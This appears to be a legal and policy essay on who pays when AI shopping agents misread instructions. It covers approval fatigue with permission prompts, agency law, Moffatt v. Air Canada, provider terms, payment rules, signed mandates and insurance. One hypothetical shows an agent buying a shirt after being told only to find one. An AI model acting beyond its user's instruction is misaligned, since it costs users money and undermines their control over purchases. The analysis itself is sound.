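People stop reading requests for approval when they get too many. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and called the problem "approval fatigue". By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command per session, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces most of these prompts.

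The asking rule includes only the direct cost of each question, but every prompt also makes the next one less effective. Suppose a tired user would catch a wrong chair order only 5% of the time, the testers' rate late in a session. Then *q* is 0.05, and the expected benefit of asking for approval falls from $108 to $5.40, barely more than the $5 cost. Under section 10, she would still have had an "opportunity" to correct a mistake of her own, because the section doesn't require her to have read the screen.

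Users have to read a question to choose between model A and model B, whereas they can approve an order by reflex. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands, though the rate may partly reflect that a plan contains more to disagree with. For an office move, an agent could put the chairs, desks and delivery dates into one plan and ask about the doubtful items there. A large nonrefundable payment should still get its own prompt, which the user is more likely to read if it is the only one that day.

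## Who bears the loss from a misunderstanding

An agent that asks questions will still misread some instructions. When it orders model A chairs for a user who wanted model B, someone has to pay the $540 restocking fee, and the agent has no money. The user will pay unless the seller has to take the chairs back for free, the provider owes her compensation, or her card company refunds her.

### The user and the seller

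Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the user cannot escape the order merely because a machine placed it, even if nobody reviewed the deal. According to the Act's official comment, which Hoffman quotes, the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". The user supplied that intention when she connected the agent to her account at the chair shop and asked it to buy.

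The section leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, so a seller who should have noticed a mistake can still lose. The federal E-SIGN Act, which gives electronic contracts similar protection, applies only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither statute specifies how far an agent can depart from its instructions before its act is no longer the user's.

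Courts use the doctrine of apparent authority to decide who bears the loss when a human agent makes a deal without permission. The principal must honor the deal if the other party reasonably believed the agent had permission, and if that belief came from something the principal said or did. Suppose a firm gives an employee the title of purchasing manager but privately tells him to spend no more than $5,000. A seller who knows his title but not his limit can enforce his order for $8,400. A court that extended the doctrine to software would probably let a seller enforce the same order from an AI agent that a user had connected to her account.

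If an agent emails a new supplier that it may spend up to $50,000, that claim alone isn't enough to bind the user. The supplier's belief that the agent has this authority must be based on something the user said or did. The belief must also be reasonable, and a seller should question an order for 5,000 chairs from a firm with 22 employees.

An order for the wrong model raises no such doubts, so the seller will almost always be able to keep the restocking fee.

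### 12,000 contracts in a weekend

A principal can also ratify an unauthorized deal, which means approving it afterwards, in words or by conduct. If she unpacks the model A chairs and lets her staff use them for a month, she will struggle to argue that nobody authorized the order. She must accept or reject the whole deal, so she can't keep the chairs and refuse the payment terms. But under section 4.06 of the agency Restatement, she can still reject the deal when she learns the material facts, if she approved it without knowing them and without realizing that she was missing any.

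Hoffman's example of 12,000 purchases, from a paper he wrote with Bridget McCormack, tests this rule. McCormack is a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) summarizes their view that the legal system is unprepared for agents that make contracts at machine speed. In the example, the company's agent mistakenly accepted an indemnification clause, which makes the company cover certain losses that would otherwise fall on the suppliers. The staff, unaware of the clause, took the goods and paid on Monday. In Hoffman's account, a principal who knowingly takes the benefit of an unauthorized deal ratifies all of it, including terms she never saw, and a company that pleads ignorance will be accused of willful blindness.

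The suppliers may not need ratification, because apparent authority may be enough. A supplier that offers its usual terms to a company's purchasing software can reasonably believe that the software is authorized to accept them. Ratification matters mainly if the clause was so unusual that a reasonable supplier would have expected a human to approve it.

If it does matter, the company has a better defense than Hoffman allows. Willful blindness means avoiding a fact that one already suspects, and on Monday the staff have no reason to suspect anything. Reading 12,000 contracts at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours, so nobody can expect them to do that before they unload the trucks. The suppliers' best reply is that software could have compared every contract with the company's standard terms in minutes. A company that lets an agent sign thousands of contracts without that check is arguably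 aware that it doesn't know what it has agreed to, and courts may treat that as accepting the risk.

If a company lawyer finds the clause on Wednesday, the staff's acceptance of goods on Thursday is much stronger evidence of ratification than their acceptance of goods on Monday. A court could make the company pay a fair price for Monday's goods without holding it to the clause.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

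Courts and tribunals have found it easier to decide cases where a company denies responsibility for its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already traveled. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out refunds after travel. He flew and then applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

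Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer didn't have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

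The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it rests on careless misinformation, so it doesn't settle when an agent can make a contract for its deployer. It also doesn't address misread instructions, since the chatbot may have understood the question and still given a false answer. Under its reasoning, though, a deployer like the chair shop, whose agent promised a customer 30 days from delivery, would probably have to honor that promise.

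The case doesn't help a user whose own agent misread her. If anything, it favors the chair seller, who is an outsider relying on the user's agent, just as Moffatt was an outsider relying on the airline's software.

### What the provider owes

A human agent who reads an instruction unreasonably may have to pay for the resulting loss. An AI agent can't pay, and its provider never saw the instruction and may have promised only access to software. If a court accepted Stern and Greenwood's argument that a company running a shopping agent can itself be the customer's legal agent, the company could be liable as a human agent can be. But *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI systems. The user therefore has to rely mainly on her contract with the provider, tort law and consumer law.

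The provider's contract usually gives the user little protection from loss. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI updated the terms for its agents, which it calls dots. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the user decides what access, authority and instructions to give them, and "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." The user must also monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with their bank or payment provider.

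The word "responsible" could mean only that she has to pay the seller, or also that she can't claim anything from OpenAI. A court could read the ambiguity against OpenAI, which wrote the sentence. Even then, her claim would be limited. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern individual accounts in the United States, provide the service "as is" and exclude liability for indirect losses. They cap OpenAI's total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of the $540 fee. Unless she opted out of arbitration in time, she must also bring her claim individually, before an arbitrator or in a small claims court.

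Consumers in Britain and the European Economic Area have better terms. OpenAI promises them "reasonable skill and care" in its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also preserve their statutory rights. The $100-or-fees cap appears only in an addendum for business use. A Londoner whose agent bought the wrong desk chair for her flat could argue that OpenAI hadn't taken reasonable care. The wrong chair alone wouldn't prove it, since a carefully built agent will still misread some instructions. Her case would be much stronger if she could show that the agent routinely ignored emails it had already opened.

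American users can ask a court to strike down the harshest terms. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports a suggestion that disclaimers putting all responsibility on users may be unconscionable. A firm that has lost only a restocking fee would find that difficult to argue. In sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code presumes that a limit on damages is unconscionable when a consumer product injures someone, but not when the loss is commercial.

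Linklaters' *Digital commerce redefined* lists negligence and product liability, alongside breach of contract, as claims that could apply when an agent misinterprets what its user intended. Both fit an agent that deletes files better than one that orders the wrong chairs, because many American courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract, and product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to other property. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. A family that loses 15 years of photographs to a defective agent could have a claim under it, but a company that loses its customer database could not. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

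### Authorized payments for the wrong thing

American payment law mainly protects customers against payments they didn't authorize and sellers who don't deliver what they promised. An agent that buys the wrong chairs usually causes neither problem, because the user let it pay and the seller shipped what the agent ordered.

For credit cards, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. A use is unauthorized if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. So apparent authority can defeat the user's claim against her card company as well as her defense against the seller. The rule for debit cards is harsher. Under the Federal Reserve's official commentary to Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now administers, a consumer who lends someone her card is fully liable even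 if he spends more than she allowed, until she tells her bank to stop accepting his payments.

These rules refer to persons, and how they apply to software isn't settled. But Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, compares using an agent to giving someone your credit card, and warns that banks treat the agent's purchases as the user's responsibility.

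A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed. Visa's Jack Forestell, quoted in The American Bazaar, said Visa will still consider whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. A misread instruction falls into the category where he saw a possible change, in which both had happened but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem."

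Sometimes the seller will bear the loss instead. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a merchant can be held responsible for a disputed charge unless it can prove that the customer authorized the payment. The chair seller may have no record of what the user told her agent. If she denies authorizing the order, the seller could lose the money even though it did nothing wrong and contract law favors its position.

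OpenAI's new wallet deals with that problem more than with misreadings. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 13, announced a payment service that American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped to build. At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use it. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how it works. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a token that stands in for her card number, and the approval leaves a record of what she allowed. Sellers still control returns, and she keeps her card's protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

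If the wallet shows the user "20 of model A, $3,600" and she approves it, her complaint is weak because the seller has excellent evidence of what she approved. Harder cases will come later, because OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely on their own, within limits on spending, categories or time. A $10,000 limit for furniture could allow an order for either model A or model B. Britain may reach that stage later. According to Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert*, payment rules that require "active consent" at the point of sale are a large part of why fully autonomous shopping agents aren't readily available there.

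The refund policy of Link, a digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe, doesn't cover an agent's misreading of an instruction. Link may refund up to $500 for a duplicate charge or one made without the user's biometric approval. But the user is responsible when an agent "selects a different product, merchant, or option than you intended", and Link tells the user to contact the agent platform. OpenAI's service terms refer users to the payment provider for errors. If a user's agent and wallet had these two policies, each provider could send the user to the other, and neither would have agreed to pay.

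American Express has promised better protection. Its *The next generation of commerce* sets out the terms of Agent Purchase Protection, which covers purchases that deviate from what the cardholder authenticated. She must first try to return the goods. American Express then covers the charge and other reasonable costs, which could include the $540 fee. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent it her authenticated intent. The company's page describes the protection as a future service, but Kiplinger's November article lists American Express as the only card provider currently offering such cover.

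The cover is weakest when instructions are unclear. American Express may reject a claim if the intent was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. "Same as last time" is more objective, but the purchase deviates from it only if the user's reading is correct. If the agent translated her words into "20 of model A" and she authenticated that version, the purchase doesn't deviate.

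### What a signed mandate can prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, is meant to give everyone in a purchase better evidence. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital records, so anyone can check who signed them and whether someone has altered them since. In the original design, an intent mandate records what the user asked the agent to buy and the limits she set, which is useful if she won't be present at the checkout. A cart mandate records her approval of specific items at a specific price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

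In the chair example, a cart mandate for 20 of model A would prove that the user approved that model. An intent mandate that repeated "same as last time, up to $9,000" would prove that she authorized a purchase, but not which model she meant, because both models fit that instruction. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, writes that a signature can prove what a user authorized, but not that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly or acted in the user's interest. Her example is a family trip booked within its $5,000 budget, with nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach.

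The records are more useful for showing who made a mistake. If the mandate contains "200", the user probably made it. If the mandate contains "20" but the order was for 200, the error came later, and the user has a better claim against both the seller and the provider. Without these records, lawyers would have to work this out from several companies' logs.

Those logs may not fit together. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The seller has an order from her account, the agent's provider has her instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used a valid access token that she approved weeks before. Luitel proposes that the provider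 turn each request into limits that other companies can check, such as "no purchase", and that the user approve those limits before the agent starts.

That would help with the shirt, where the limit is clear. For the chairs, the misreading could be in the translation itself, and a hurried user might approve it without noticing. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records and would direct a federal standards body to work on verifying delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the different companies' systems.

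### Five versions of the loss

The table gives the likely result under American law for five versions of the chair order, assuming that the seller charges its usual 15% fee on returns and that the provider's terms resemble OpenAI's US terms.

| What went wrong | Who bears the loss | How settled | Who could prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable misreading: the agent can find only the colleague's order and buys model A | User ($540) | Fairly settled with the seller, largely untested with the provider | Provider, by showing the model and price before paying |
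| Unreasonable misreading: the agent has read her email about "the $420 chairs" and still buys model A | User ($540), less any capped claim against the provider | Fairly settled with the seller, unsettled with the provider | Provider |
| User's slip: she types "200" for "20" | User ($4,860), unless the seller had reason to know | Fairly settled with the seller, untested with the provider | User by rereading, or provider by flagging unusual quantities |
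| Seller's obvious error: model B is listed at $4.20 | Seller can cancel, so the user loses only the bargain | Fairly settled, but less so if only software noticed the error | Seller |
| Provider's defect: an update makes the agent order 20 of model A twice | User ($540), less any capped claim against the provider | Unsettled | Provider |

In most rows, the person who bears the loss isn't the one who could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose a provider's agent places 100,000 orders a year and misreads 1% of them, at a cost of $540 each. Its users lose $540,000 a year. A better confirmation screen that cost $50,000 and prevented half of those mistakes would save users $270,000 a year, but a provider that pays for none of the mistakes would save nothing by building it. The provider may still build it to keep its customers, though they can't easily compare how often different agents misread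 instructions.

In the seller's row, the law lets the seller cancel even though it can check its price list more easily than anyone else. That exception makes sense because holding the seller to the price would cost it $8,316 in revenue for one misplaced decimal point and give the user chairs at a price she had no good reason to expect. The seller already has some reason to be careful, since canceled orders waste its time and annoy its customers.

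The last column also depends on how the product works. With an approval screen, the user can catch a wrong model at a glance, so a provider could add one and then blame her for every mistake. But Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people often catch nothing at a glance, so an approval screen may be a poor precaution in practice, even though it takes the least effort.

### The case for making the user pay

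The simplest view is that a person who delegates a task should bear the risk. The user chose the agent, set its spending limit, and gets the benefit when it works. She is also the only person who knows which chair she wants. Holding her to the agent's orders lets sellers deal with agents without checking each customer's instructions. The majority in *Quoine v B2C2* likewise held traders to the automated system they had chosen.

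This is convincing between the user and the seller, but much less so between the user and the provider, because the user can't inspect the model, retrain it or find out why it ignored her email. Her losses are also usually too small to sue over, so the provider, which could fix the problem, may hardly hear about it.

Defenders of user liability can answer that the user still controls how much is at stake. Kiplinger, for example, advises giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance. If providers had to cover every mistake, they would also raise their prices, and careful users would pay for those who write vague orders. That is a fair reason to leave some losses with the user, but a limited balance only reduces the loss from a misreading and doesn't make the misreading less likely.

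### The case for making the provider pay

The provider can correct a common misreading once for everybody. It also sees mistakes across thousands of users, so it can predict their cost and include it in the price. Wagman suggests allocating losses in advance, for example to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. She points out that the card industry did this when it moved to chip cards, by making whichever party hadn't adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit fraud. Provider liability could also work like a penalty default, since a provider could avoid it by having its agent ask the user for clarification.

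If the provider bears the loss, a user who regrets buying model A could claim that she meant model B and have the provider pay for the return. The loss can also far exceed the price of the service. The $4,860 fee on 180 unwanted chairs equals about 20 years of a $20 monthly subscription.

A provider could address both problems by accepting liability only for unreasonable readings and requiring explicit approval above a certain amount. The user's private meaning would be irrelevant. An arbitrator would look at her instruction and the files the agent could open, and decide whether a reasonable reader could have chosen model A. The provider usually has the logs, so it should have to produce them. The user would bear the loss from reasonable misreadings, as a principal does under *Ireland v Livingston*. This seems the fairest rule for the second row of the table, though it would work only if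 arbitrators could decide many small cases cheaply.

### The case for sharing or insuring the loss

According to Hoffman, a failed purchase can involve the buyer, the supplier, the purchasing platform, the makers of the agent software and the model, the tool vendors and the payment processor. If nobody has divided the risk beforehand, each can blame the others for years. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes how Visa already requires companies that provide agent payments to authenticate the user's instruction, enforce her limits and keep records. But a company that follows those rules can still face customer claims that its agent exceeded its authority.

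Insurance could pay the user before that argument is settled. American Express's protection is one version. Lichtenberg (2026) reports another, the Agentic Risk Standard, which researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies proposed in April. It draws on insurance and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until agreed conditions are met. In the chair example, an escrow service could hold the $3,600 until the user had seen which model was coming.

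An insurer, however, will want to pay only for mistakes it can verify, so users who give vague instructions may get the worst cover. Insurance can also make everyone less careful. If American Express pays for the wrong chairs, the provider has little more reason to improve its agent than it would if the user had to pay.

The insurer can deal with the second problem by charging providers according to their agents' records, or by refusing to cover agents that make too many mistakes. American Express already requires registration, so it could remove a bad agent from the list. The first problem is harder, but a policy could cover any order that a reasonable reader would have questioned, including one based on vague words. An insurer could price this cover from past claims, because the cost of ordering the wrong chairs is known. Fifteen years of family photographs would be much harder to insure,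 since no payment would bring them back.
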